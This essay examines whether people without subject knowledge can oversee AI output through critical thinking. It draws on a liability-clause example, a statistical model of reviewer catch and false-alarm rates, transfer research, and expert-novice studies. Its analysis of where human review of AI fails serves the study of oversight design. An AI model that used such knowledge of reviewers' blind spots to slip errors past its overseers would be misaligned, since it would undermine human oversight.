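# Can Non-Experts Oversee AI Work by Critical Thinking Alone?

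## What it means to oversee work one could not do oneself

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people check an AI system's work and can accept, reject, correct or escalate it. These people often lack training in the subject of the work. Employers who want staff to check AI output, and lawmakers who require human review, tend to assume that good reasoning is enough. Philosophers and education researchers have long asked how much good reasoning can achieve without knowledge of the subject.

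Suppose a sales manager at a small software firm, who has no legal training, asks an AI to draft the clause that limits what the firm owes a customer if the software fails. The draft caps the firm's liability at twelve months of fees in one sentence and at twenty-four months in another. The manager spots the contradiction, as most careful readers would. But the cap also covers deliberate wrongdoing, and the courts that would hear a dispute strike out any clause that does so. A contract lawyer would see this flaw right away, but the manager could reread the clause many times and still approve it, because nothing in the text hints at the problem.

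The manager caught the contradiction with a domain-general skill, which is a reasoning skill that works in any subject. Catching the other flaw takes domain knowledge, which is the facts, methods and experience particular to one subject. A non-expert is a person without training or experience in the subject of the work, so even a skilled surgeon can be a non-expert when reading a contract.

Overseeing a draft takes more than reading it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk, for instance by correcting an output, halting a process or escalating a decision. An overseer therefore needs both the understanding to recognise when to act and the control to do it. The manager has the control, because he or she can refuse to sign. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox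 in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) recounts that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the same kind of control, in that users must be able to "disregard, override, or reverse" an output. Article 14 also requires that users can understand the system's capabilities and limitations, but that knowledge would not help much with contract law. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

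### What critical thinking includes

The most widely used definition of critical thinking comes from a panel of 46 scholars and educators, about half of them from philosophy departments. The philosopher Peter Facione ran the panel for the American Philosophical Association in 1988 and 1989 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions, read one another's anonymous replies, and revise their views until they reach enough agreement. *Critical Thinking* (Facione, 1990) reports that the panel defined critical thinking as "purposeful, self-regulatory judgment" that draws on six skills: interpretation, analysis, evaluation, inference, explanation and self-regulation. The panel also described the dispositions of a good critical thinker, such as inquisitiveness, open-mindedness and diligence in seeking information. Later research on teaching builds on this description,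 according to *Critical thinking as an instructional goal*, a review by the German education research service Clearinghouse Unterricht.

A person may have the skill to judge whether information is true but lack the disposition to use it, as Center for Assessment (2021) points out. This matters for oversight because a manager who signs without reading will miss a contradiction they had the skill to spot.

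The panel agreed that critical thinking skills themselves cross subjects, but that "exercising them successfully in certain contexts demands domain-specific knowledge." This is a considered opinion, not based on measurement. The panel didn't specify which contexts it meant, so they may or may not include checking a contract clause written by an AI.

The definition of critical thinking can also settle the question in advance. The panel described the ideal critical thinker as "well-informed" and counted a larger base of information among the ways to improve one's critical thinking. If critical thinking includes knowing contract law, then of course a critical thinker can check contracts. The question has an interesting answer only if critical thinking means the skill and habit of judging claims and arguments by reasons and evidence, and excludes knowledge of the subject's facts and methods.

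To know which contract clauses to ask a lawyer about, the manager needs some idea of where the law is likely to cause trouble. Self-examination, one of the panel's sub-skills, doesn't supply this. In Facione's account, it includes judging how far gaps in one's own knowledge affect one's thinking. A manager who is good at this would realize they don't know how courts treat a particular kind of clause and would call a lawyer, but the same reasoning applies to every clause in every contract.

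### Three claims of different strength

People who say that critical thinking equips someone to oversee AI may mean quite different things.

They may mean that critical thinking alone is enough. On this view, the manager needs no legal training or special help, because anyone who reads closely enough and asks good questions will notice a flawed clause. If so, careful reasoners without legal training should catch nearly as many bad clauses as lawyers do.

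A more modest claim is that critical thinking is enough when combined with tools or procedures, such as a checklist, a search engine, an AI that criticises the first AI's draft, or a rule that certain clauses always go to a lawyer. If so, a manager with the right aid should be able to oversee the work as well as a lawyer could. But aids often contain domain knowledge. A manager who follows a checklist written by a lawyer is using the lawyer's knowledge. That may be good oversight, but it still depends on someone having known the law.

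The weakest claim is that critical thinking helps but cannot replace subject knowledge. The manager who reasons well would oversee the work better than one who doesn't, but not as well as the lawyer, and no tool would close that gap. The Delphi panel's finding is closest to this claim.

All of them need a standard of success. One possible standard is matching the lawyer. But if a firm would otherwise sign the AI's drafts unread, the manager's review only has to leave the firm better off than no review would. Simple arithmetic shows that even this lower standard can be surprisingly hard to meet.

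### Scoring a reviewer

Suppose an AI answers questions that have two possible answers, and it is right with probability *p*. A reviewer either accepts each answer or rejects it and chooses the other one. The reviewer's catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong answers they reject, and their false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of right answers they reject.

The final answer is right if the AI was right and the reviewer left it alone, or if the AI was wrong and the reviewer overturned it. So:

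accuracy after review = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*d*

Someone who accepts everything unread has *d* = 0 and *f* = 0, and scores *p*. This is the deference baseline. Review changes accuracy by (1 − *p*)*d* − *pf*, which is the errors it removes minus the errors it introduces. It therefore beats deference only if:

*d*/*f* > *p*/(1 − *p*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is right. It equals 3 when the AI is 75% accurate, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

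Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10% of right ones. If the reviewer checks 1,000 answers from an AI that is 75% accurate, they fix 100 of the 250 wrong answers and spoil 75 of the 750 right ones, so accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.775. If the AI is 95% accurate, the same reviewer fixes 20 of the 50 wrong answers but spoils 95 of the 950 right ones, so accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.875, even though the reviewer is just as skilled. Because the reviewer's catch rate is four times their false-rejection rate (*d*/*f* = 4), they raise accuracy when the AI is less than 80% accurate and lower it when the AI is more accurate than that.

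The same problem arises in psychological testing. *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) argues that a test is worth using only if it yields more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. If 95 patients in 100 lack a disorder, a clinician who tells everyone they are healthy is right 95 times, and many respectable tests do worse. A positive result multiplies the prior odds by *d*/*f*, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. This follows from Bayes' rule, which *Information Graphs Incorporating Predictive Values of Disease Forecasts* applies to predictions of crop disease. When the AI is 95% accurate, the odds that a given answer is wrong are 1 to 19, and the reviewer's objection raises them to 4 to 19. The AI is still right about 83% of the time when the reviewer objects, so overturning its answer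 is a mistake.

The reviewer could often do better by objecting less. Signal detection theory, a psychological account of how people tell signals from noise, separates sensitivity from bias (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015, *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying this distinction to oversight, where sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors and bias is how readily the person reports one on given evidence. A reviewer who demands more evidence before objecting will catch fewer errors and raise fewer false alarms, and the false alarms usually drop faster. Someone who catches only a fifth of errors but rejects just one right answer in a thousand lifts a 99% accurate AI to about 99.1%. The manager who objects only to glaring faults, such as two different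 caps in one clause, may be this sort of reviewer, but one who has learned to question everything may not be. A questioning habit on its own shifts bias, and it raises sensitivity only if the questions separate bad clauses from good ones.

We learn little about a reviewer from a single accuracy figure. Researchers on human-AI decisions call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. A reviewer who accepts everything from an accurate system will score well, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) classes this as mere compliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) finds that the same gain in a team's accuracy can come from telling good advice from bad or from just accepting more of the good advice. Distinguishing these cases requires the rates of both over-reliance and under-reliance. The trade-off between the two also arises in scalable oversight,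 the study of methods meant to let people supervise AI systems that exceed them at the task. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) treats this trade-off as a main obstacle for raters who work with AI help.

Whether oversight appears to work also depends on what it is compared with. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) distinguishes improving on unaided humans from improving on the strongest available arrangement. If a firm finds that its managers write better contracts with AI than without, it has shown only the first kind of improvement, which may not mean that their oversight works. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) uses "complementarity" for cases where human and AI together beat both the human alone and the AI alone. When the human is a non-expert and the AI is good, the AI alone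 is normally harder to beat.

### Unequal costs, expert help and open-ended work

One kind of mistake is often worse than the other, which the rule so far ignores. Holding back a sound clause may delay the firm by a day, while approving a bad one may lead to a lawsuit. If a missed error costs the firm *M* and a false alarm costs it *F*, review beats deference when *d*/*f* exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*) multiplied by *F*/*M*. Suppose a missed error costs ten times as much. The required ratio then falls from 19 to 1.9 for the 95% accurate AI, and our reviewer, with a ratio of 4, becomes worth having. For the 99% accurate AI it falls only to 9.9, and the reviewer still does harm. The computer scientist Charles Elkan's rule for unequal costs, which *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) sets out, is equivalent. Under it, a reviewer should reject an answer whenever the chance that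 it is wrong exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*), here about 9%. The reduction in the required ratio depends on false alarms costing less than missed errors. If the manager responds to a false alarm by replacing a sound clause with a bad one, the firm ends up with a bad contract anyway and the reduction disappears.

Sending rejected work to an expert makes a bigger difference. If the lawyer always gets it right, false alarms no longer lower accuracy, and accuracy after review becomes *p* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Review is then more accurate than simply accepting the AI's work as long as the reviewer catches some errors, but the lawyer has to spend time on everything the reviewer rejects.

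| AI accuracy | *d*/*f* needed if the reviewer overturns | Accuracy if the reviewer overturns | Accuracy if a perfect expert decides | Share of answers sent to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.775 | 0.85 | 17.5% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.875 | 0.97 | 11.5% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.895 | 0.994 | 10.3% |

*Results for a reviewer with a catch rate of 0.4 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1.*

The lawyer reads fewer than two clauses for each error found with the 75% accurate AI, and about 26 with the 99% accurate AI. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates US food assistance payments where an AI flags cases and people correct them, also counts the time staff spend on false flags and on real errors that they then fail to correct. A fair test of the manager would compare the manager's choices with a random sample of the same size. If the firm sent the lawyer a random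 11.5% of the clauses from the 95% accurate AI, accuracy would reach about 95.6%. The manager's selection raises it to 97%, so the manager is contributing something here.

Real experts also make mistakes. If the lawyer is right with probability *e* on every clause that arrives, the required ratio is *p*/(1 − *p*) multiplied by (1 − *e*)/*e*. If the lawyer is exactly as accurate as the AI, the ratio is 1, which any reviewer better than chance can meet. Assuming the same *e* for every clause probably makes the arrangement look better than it is, because the clauses the AI gets wrong may be hard for lawyers too.

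A contract clause, however, can be written in more than two ways. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) explains that the psychologist Paul Meehl, who spent decades comparing statistical prediction with clinical judgment, limited the comparison to questions with a small list of possible outcomes. In open-ended work, rejecting a draft does not supply a correct one, so someone has to repair it and may do so badly. A draft can also have several defects, some more serious than others, and the worst may be an omission. The catch rate is no longer fixed either, because it depends on how long the reviewer looks.

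The model in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) fits such work better. A draft is defective with probability *q*. A defect takes κ minutes to find on average and *R* minutes to repair, and one that slips through takes up *c* minutes later. Checking saves time only if *q* exceeds κ/(*c* − *R*). In Lijo's example, κ is 5, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so the threshold is about 0.85%. When *q* is above the threshold, a reviewer who spends the best amount of time checking lets defects through at exactly the threshold rate, however good the AI is.

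Suppose those numbers describe the lawyer, and the manager needs an hour to find what the lawyer finds in five minutes. The manager's threshold is then about 10%. If one draft in five is defective, the lawyer lets through 0.85% and the manager 10%. If one draft in twenty is defective, the lawyer should still check, but the manager does best to sign without reading. The model also overstates how well the manager would do, because it assumes that anyone who looks long enough will find every defect, which is doubtful for the clause that the courts would strike out, and it leaves out the harm a reviewer does by "repairing" a sound draft.

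All of these formulas require the AI's error rate, which the manager cannot determine from the drafts. Ferrario and colleagues note that complementarity can be measured only after the fact, against the correct answers, and the same is true of *p*, *d* and *f*. In Lijo's example, a firm that wants 95% confidence that it can safely stop checking needs 352 audited drafts in a row without a defect. For contract clauses, the auditor would have to know contract law.

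## Whether critical thinking learned in one subject carries over to another

A firm that relies on a reviewer's general reasoning is counting on transfer, which means applying what was learned in one setting to another. Psychologists call transfer near when the new problem resembles the ones a person practised on, and far when it doesn't. If the sales manager learned to weigh evidence in a history degree and now applies that training to a liability clause, that is far transfer. Philosophers of education have argued for decades about whether to expect far transfer, and psychologists have tested for it in experiments.

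### The dispute between Ennis and McPeck

The American philosopher Robert Ennis holds that many principles of good reasoning apply in every field. Ennis's *The Nature of Critical Thinking* defines critical thinking as reasonable, reflective thinking about what to believe or do, and lists abilities that a person could use on any topic. One is judging a source, partly by asking whether it has a conflict of interest, which is useful for reading both drug trials and used-car advertisements. Someone who can tell a necessary condition from a sufficient one can also do so in tax law or botany. On this view, a college can teach such principles in a separate course and expect students to use them in other subjects.

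John McPeck, a philosopher at the University of Western Ontario, replied that thinking is always thinking about something. In *The Evaluation of Critical Thinking Programs* (1984), McPeck points out that a person may type fast, run slowly and take all day to change a car's muffler, so it would be odd to suppose that one skill of "general speediness" lay behind all three. McPeck argues that "general reasoning ability" makes no more sense, and that the main ingredient of critical thinking is knowledge of the field in question.

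McPeck also thought that test designers had mistaken achievements for abilities. Reaching the summit of a mountain is an achievement, but it does not prove that someone can climb, because they may have gone up by helicopter. "Recognising underlying assumptions" is also an achievement. A lawyer may do it with a contract and a doctor with a diagnosis, but this does not prove that they used the same skill.

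According to David Hitchcock in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, critics of McPeck's central argument pointed out that writing, like thinking, is always about something, yet teachers can teach general writing skills, at least up to a point. McPeck needed to explain why thinking is different, and in Hitchcock's judgment he never did.

Ennis (1989) separated three claims that people tend to treat as one. The conceptual claim is that a thinking skill is by definition a skill in some subject. Hitchcock's counter-example is the ability to notice when someone has confused necessary and sufficient conditions. The epistemological claim is that what counts as a good reason differs between fields. This is clearly true to some extent, since authenticating a Picasso and solving a differential equation require different methods. The domain claim is that people who think critically in one area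 often fail to do so in another. Ennis saw something valuable in the epistemological and domain claims, but complained that "field", "domain" and "subject" are very vague. It isn't obvious, for example, whether contract law is a field of its own or part of a larger one.

The domain claim is the one that matters for oversight, and it seems testable by experiment. McPeck doubted that any experiment could be neutral, because people with different conceptions of critical thinking will disagree about which test results count. In the same way, a Freudian calls a therapy successful when the patient stops feeling troubled, a behaviourist only when the behaviour stops. This worry is much smaller for oversight, because someone who knows which AI outputs are wrong can count how many of them a reviewer rejects, whatever anyone means by "critical thinking".

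The two camps were also closer than they sounded. McPeck accepted that the disposition to suspend judgment is general. Adler (1991), in *Critical Thinking, A Deflated Defense*, grants McPeck that there is no single skill of reasoning, but denies that this makes courses in critical thinking pointless. Davies regards the choice between "generalists" and "specifists" as a fallacy, because a person can accept both general and subject-specific skills. Hitchcock says both sides agree that critical thinking about any topic requires background knowledge of it. So neither side claims that a careful reasoner who knows no law could check contracts as well as a lawyer. They disagree about how much general principles add once a person knows something about the subject.

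McPeck also conceded, in passing, that he knew of no reputable researcher in mental testing who believed in a general reasoning ability "save for I.Q." People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A firm that hires clever managers may therefore get better reviewers, even if no course could have taught those managers to review better. Most of the experiments on transfer concern teaching, so they provide little evidence about hiring.

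### Knowing the advice and being able to follow it

The cognitive psychologist Daniel Willingham (2007) argues in *Critical Thinking: Why Is It So Hard to Teach?* that critical thinking depends on subject knowledge. Pupils who are often told to look at an issue from multiple perspectives will learn that they should, but they can't do it if they know too little about the issue to know what the other perspectives are.

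Willingham describes a second kind of failure. A student who has learned to discuss the American Revolution from both the British and the American side may never think to ask how Germans saw the Second World War, even if they know enough to answer. A maxim can help here by reminding people to ask the question, but it doesn't give them the knowledge to answer it. The manager could adopt the maxim "consider how a court would read this clause" and still have no idea how a court would read it.

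I think the argument holds for some maxims better than for others.

A person can follow the instruction "check that figures which should agree do agree" with almost no further guidance, and the manager needed nothing more to catch the conflicting caps. But to follow "consider the alternatives", a person has to recall the alternatives from memory.

Perkins and Salomon (1989), in *Are Cognitive Skills Context-Bound?*, argue that each camp oversimplified, and that general strategies and specialised knowledge work "in close partnership". In their example, a king asks a chess master for advice on a war. The master knows that controlling the centre of the board is an advantage. That may be useful advice for a war too, but only to someone who can work out what the "centre" of that war is.

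In *Rocky Roads to Transfer*, the psychologists Salomon and Perkins also describe two ways transfer can happen, which they call the low road and the high road. On the low road, long and varied practice makes a habit so automatic that a new situation triggers it. A manager who has reconciled invoices for years may notice mismatched figures in a contract without trying. On the high road, a person deliberately abstracts a principle from one case and looks for other cases where it applies, which takes effort and is easy to skip.

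The psychologist David Ausubel, whom McPeck quotes with approval, raised a harder objection to general strategies. He thought a strategy broad enough to suit every discipline could hardly be specific enough to help with any particular problem. If he were right, no rule would be both general and useful, but the experiments on transfer found at least one that is.

### The fortress and the tumour

The best-known experiments on transfer are in Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak's *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), which used an older puzzle. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, while a weak ray would harm neither. How can a doctor destroy the tumour and spare the tissue?

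The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up to full strength only where they meet. About one student in ten thinks of this without help.

Gick and Holyoak first had students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but the defenders have mined them all. A small group can pass safely, while a whole army would set off the mines. The general splits the army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive at once. Students then tried to solve the tumour puzzle, which has the same solution with rays in place of soldiers.

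About 30% of the students solved the puzzle. When the experimenters told them that the story might help, the figure rose to about 75%. The hint gave no new information about rays or tumours. Many students had understood the story's solution minutes earlier and could adapt it, but did not notice that it applied to the puzzle. In a later paper, *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak had people compare two stories with the same solution before seeing the puzzle. Those who grasped what the stories had in common were more likely to solve it without a hint.

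People can fail to apply a solution they have seen even when they know that it fits a new problem. Willingham reports an experiment in which people read a worked problem about buying vegetables for a garden, and later met one about a marching band with between 45 and 200 players. When the band marches in rows of 12, 8 or 3, one player is left over, but in rows of five, no one is. The least common multiple of 12, 8 and 3 is 24, so the number of players must be one more than a multiple of 24 and also divisible by five, which leaves 145. Only 19% saw that the garden solution would work. After a hint that the two problems were similar, 35% solved the band problem.

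To transfer a skill, a person has to recognise that it applies, recall it, and then apply it. Van Peppen, van Gog and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying obstacles to transfer of critical thinking skills*, tried to find out which of these steps students struggle with. They taught critical thinking to 196 students in a laboratory and 104 in a classroom, then varied the support students received on the transfer problems. According to *Easier Said Than Taught* (Yang, 2026), a review of research on teaching critical thinking, many students could recognise and recall the right principle but could not apply it.

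Someone who reviews AI work always has a kind of hint, since the task itself implies that something may be wrong, but it is much weaker than the hint Gick and Holyoak gave their students. The students had to think back to only one recent story, while a reviewer has to search everything they have ever learned. The tumour puzzle also included all the facts about rays needed to solve it, but the manager's draft left out the rule that courts use to strike out clauses.

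Familiarity can make the right idea come to mind without any hint. Willingham describes a puzzle about a treasure hunter who must find the way back out of a cave with only a flashlight, a bag and a few other common items. About 75% of American students thought of the solution, which is to leave a trail of sand, compared with 25% of Chinese students, probably because most of the Americans had grown up with *Hansel and Gretel*. With a puzzle based on a Chinese folk tale, the results reversed. The two groups may have been equally good at reasoning, but what they already knew determined which problems looked easy. Something similar seems to happen when experts look at work in their own field.

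### Statistical rules that did carry over

Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett had more success when they taught the law of large numbers, a rule from statistics, in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (1986). The law implies that small samples vary more than large ones, so an extreme result from a few cases is weak evidence. Some people studied the rule itself, some studied worked examples, some did both, and a control group did neither. The training took about 25 minutes.

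Everyone then reasoned about everyday problems, such as how to judge a person or a product from a few observations. Each kind of training led people to use the rule more often and better, and the combination worked best. People who had seen the rule applied to one type of problem used it about as well on the others.

In another experiment, the researchers telephoned students who were taking a statistics course and presented the call as a survey about sport. One question was why baseball players who win a prize for the best first season usually do worse in their second. A good answer is that an outstanding season is partly due to luck, which is unlikely to hold for another year. More than twice as many students gave this kind of answer at the end of the course as at the start. Since nothing about the call reminded them of statistics, this is good evidence of far transfer.

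In a 1991 follow-up by Fong and Nisbett, carryover between subjects weakened somewhat over two weeks. They trained people with examples from either sport or ability testing. People tested the same day did equally well on problems from both areas. Two weeks later, people did better on problems from the area they had trained in, but they still beat untrained people on problems from the other.

The rules people learn also depend on what they study. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), by Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Nisbett, compared graduate students in four subjects. Over two years, psychology students improved by about 70% on problems of statistics and research method, some of them from everyday life. Medical students improved less, and law and chemistry students hardly at all. Psychologists spend those years working with messy data about people, which chemists seldom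 need to do. A degree apparently teaches the general rules that its subject uses, so a firm could not assume that a highly educated person had learned them all.

These results answer Ausubel's objection, at least for one family of rules. The law of large numbers is general, yet it helps with particular problems, and a confident claim based on few cases is a recognisable cue to apply it. A statistician who knows no medicine could use it to question such a claim in an AI's summary of a drug trial with twelve patients. The rule is therefore useful for oversight, as Ennis would predict, but it helps detect only one type of error.

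Children can learn a general rule of this kind too. In a study Willingham describes, researchers taught second- to fourth-grade pupils to vary one thing at a time when designing an experiment. The pupils could still do this seven months later, with different materials and a different experimenter. But to control all the relevant variables, a person must know which ones might matter, and that depends on the subject.

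More recent classroom research is less encouraging about far transfer. Yang, a graduate student at Temple University, reviewed 31 articles for the University of Connecticut's education journal and concluded that near transfer is achievable but far transfer is hard to achieve. One of the better results came from a physics laboratory course in which students repeatedly compared their data with a model and decided what to change. They became 12 times as likely as other students to propose or make improvements to their methods, and four times as likely to identify a model's limitations. Some of these gains lasted into the next year's course. Finding a model's faults is close to what an overseer does, but these students were doing it within the subject they were studying.

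Yang also reports on an eight-week course on electricity and magnetism at an Ethiopian university. Students whose lessons taught critical thinking explicitly did better than the others on tests that went beyond the course but stayed within science, but no better on everyday problems. This seems to conflict with the results of Fong and colleagues, who improved everyday reasoning. One possible reason is that Fong's group taught a single rule and then gave problems that the rule could solve, while the physics course was meant to teach critical thinking in general. Yang's paper is a narrative review, so it gives no overall estimate of how much transfers, and most of the successes it covers are near transfer because that is what most researchers have studied.

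### How much teaching raises test scores

In *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (2015), Philip Abrami and colleagues pooled 341 effect sizes from the stronger experiments on teaching critical thinking. One study could supply several effect sizes. The average effect was *g* = 0.30 on tests of generic critical thinking and 0.57 on tests of critical thinking about particular content.

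The statistic *g* expresses the difference between two groups relative to how much individuals vary:

*g* = *J* × (mean of taught group − mean of untaught group) / *s*

Here *s* is the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread within the groups, and *J* is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.30 puts the average taught student above about 62% of untaught students. A randomly chosen taught student would outscore a randomly chosen untaught one about 58% of the time. For a *g* of 0.57, these figures are about 72% and 66%.

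The larger gain on content tests could have causes other than critical thinking being specific to its subject. Tests about particular content usually resemble the lessons more closely, so they measure near transfer. Students may also have learned more of the content. Clearinghouse Unterricht's summary of Abrami's work reports that critical thinking instruction also raised ordinary subject achievement, by 0.33. If a course improves a general skill and also adds some knowledge, a content test will measure both gains, while a generic test will measure only the gain in skill.

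*g* also depends on the spread of scores. If teaching adds three marks on both a generic test and a content test, but the standard deviation is 10 marks on the first and 5.3 on the second, *g* is 0.30 for the first and 0.57 for the second. And the two averages come from partly different studies, with different students and teachers. A better test of whether critical thinking is specific to a subject would be to teach it in one subject, then examine the same students in that subject and in another they know equally well.

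The 0.30 does not establish a general skill either, because the exercises in a critical thinking course may closely resemble the items on a critical thinking test. According to Clearinghouse Unterricht, however, it made no significant difference whether teachers taught abstract principles in separate lessons or worked them into a subject. This is a problem for McPeck, because separate lessons in thinking should have done worse if they were futile. Teaching the principles explicitly and then applying them to concrete topics had the best results, but Hitchcock notes that this advantage could be due to chance, and that most of the studies did not follow students long enough to see whether the gains lasted.

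Critical thinking appears to improve more over a whole college education than from a single course. Christopher Huber and Nathan Kuncel, in *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), estimated that students gain about 0.59 of a standard deviation in critical thinking skill over four years. Some of that gain may come from growing older, since most of the studies did not compare students with people of the same age outside college. Huber and Kuncel also found that curriculum-wide programmes to improve critical thinking did not necessarily add to the long-term gain. This is compatible with Abrami's result, because a course can put its students ahead for a while, and then other students may catch up or the advantage may fade.

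Researchers are still trying to work out why some programmes are more effective than others. *A Critical Analysis of Critical Thinking Interventions in Higher Education* (2025), in the *Review of Educational Research*, examines college programmes by their focus, length, participant characteristics and other features.

Some individual studies have found larger gains. The Collegiate Learning Assessment, or CLA+, is a 90-minute test in which students read a set of documents, write a recommendation and answer 25 multiple-choice questions. Scores range from 400 to 1600. In 2026 the test's publisher reported results for 178 students on a one-year business master's course at a large American public university.

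| Teaching in critical thinking | Students | Average CLA+ score | Self-rated effort (2–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2019) | 29 | 1133 | 6.5 |
| Trained teachers, method not taught explicitly (2024 and 2025) | 67 | 1251 | 7.1 |
| Method taught explicitly, with a practice task (2022 and 2025) | 82 | 1288 | 8.1 |

The gap between the first and second groups is about one standard deviation, more than three times Abrami's average. But the students were not randomly assigned to groups. They came from different years, the untaught group was small, and no test at the start of the course checked whether the groups began at the same level. The students with explicit teaching also tried harder, leading the second group by more than half a standard deviation in effort but less than 0.4 in score. They had also practised on a task designed for the same skills, so much of their gain could be near transfer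 even if the teaching caused all of it.

### What the tests leave out

Standardised tests of critical thinking measure skills that an overseer could use. By Hitchcock's count, 24 of the 76 items on one version of the Cornell test concern the credibility of statements, and 11 of the 34 on the California test concern inference. On the Collegiate Learning Assessment, students must judge which of the documents they are given are reliable.

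To be fair to students from every subject, though, such tests have to avoid specialised knowledge or supply it. A person can therefore find the flaw in a test passage by reading it carefully, perhaps alongside the other documents provided. Careful reading can catch two conflicting caps in a contract, but not a clause that the courts would strike out. None of these tests involves finding errors in expert-level work outside one's own subject, so an employer cannot tell from a high score how well someone would do that.

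We also can't convert a *g* of 0.30 into the share of errors a reviewer would catch. The tests give credit for right answers and do not separate errors caught from false alarms. If most of the arguments in a test are flawed, a student who has only become more suspicious will score higher without reviewing any better. To measure the benefit for oversight, researchers would have to give trained and untrained people the same expert-level documents, some sound and some with known errors, and count both the errors they miss and the false alarms they raise.

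## What experts see, and where skilled generalists do as well or better

Psychologists have long compared experts with beginners on the same material. In most of their experiments, people remember or sort things rather than find faults, but the results show what subject knowledge lets a person notice.

### Chess, physics and baseball

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, gave a master, a strong amateur and a beginner five seconds to look at a chess position, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on the real positions.

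So the master did not simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon proposed that short-term memory holds only about five items, but a master can store a familiar group of four or five pieces, which they call a chunk, as a single item. Chunks are patterns that recur across many games. In a later set of nine positions, the master recognised four of the games, yet recalled those positions hardly better than the rest (83% of pieces against 79%).

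Chase and Simon tested only one master, but the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had already found the same superior recall in other masters and grandmasters. Later experiments found that strong players recall even random positions slightly better than weaker players do.

De Groot also found that masters consider no more moves than weaker players do. Good moves occur to them early, while weaker players spend a lot of time analysing bad ones. A non-expert who reviews a contract diligently could similarly spend an hour on clauses that a lawyer would approve at a glance. Chase and Simon's master also complained that some positions looked "unreasonable". Someone who knows what normal positions look like can sense that one is odd before working out why.

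Experts and beginners in physics draw different conclusions from the same words. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook problems to eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course. Both groups sorted the problems by how they would solve them, without solving them. The undergraduates mostly sorted by the objects in the problem, putting blocks on inclined planes in one group and rotating things in another. The doctoral students sorted by the law that would solve the problem, such as the conservation of energy. They also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

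The researchers then asked two physicists and two beginners which features of a problem had suggested an approach. The beginners named things in the text, such as friction or a spring. The physicists named features that the text often did not state, such as "no external forces". In a separate test, beginners and graduate students circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was, and they circled largely the same ones. Beginners could find the important words by reading carefully, but they did not see what those words implied.

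Chi and colleagues had eight people in each group, so the line between experts and beginners may look sharper than it is. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh gave three whole classes a similar task, using some of the original problems, and their findings contrast with the earlier ones.

In *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, Recht and Leslie (1988) tried to compare subject knowledge directly with a general skill, reading comprehension. They chose 64 pupils aged about 12 to 14 who were either good or poor readers and knew either a lot or a little about baseball. Each pupil read a 625-word account of half an inning, acted it out with wooden figures, and retold it.

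| | Knew a lot about baseball | Knew little about baseball |
|---|---|---|
| Good readers | 131.5 | 68.4 |
| Poor readers | 113.8 | 48.4 |

*Average number of ideas recalled, out of 197.*

Poor readers who knew baseball recalled far more than good readers who didn't. They also made fewer mistakes with the figures, an average of 0.7 compared with 2.2. Recht and Leslie found no significant effect of reading ability and concluded that knowledge can make up for weak reading.

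Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn (2020), in *Some context on context*, reply that the study provides no evidence about the relative importance of reading skill and knowledge. Each group had only 16 pupils, and the researchers had left out children who struggled to recognise words, so the good and poor readers may not have differed enough to reveal an effect. They are right that failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none, and the published averages suggest that there was one. At the same level of knowledge, good readers recalled about 19 more ideas than poor readers, while knowing baseball added about 64. Taken alone, the 19-idea gap would be significant by the usual test (*F* = 7.2, where 4.0 is enough). Recht and Leslie didn't report that test because their combined test of all eight measures was not significant. General reading skill therefore probably helped, but less than a third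 as much as knowledge did.

Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn prefer an older experiment by John Bransford and Marcia Johnson, who played people a passage that used ordinary words but was almost impossible to follow. People who first saw a picture of the scene understood and remembered the passage much better, while those who saw the picture afterwards did not. Another of Bransford and Johnson's passages makes sense once readers learn it is about washing clothes, because they already know how to do that. Telling the sales manager that a paragraph is a limitation-of-liability clause would not help in the same way, because the manager doesn't know what such clauses normally contain.

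### Errors that leave nothing on the page

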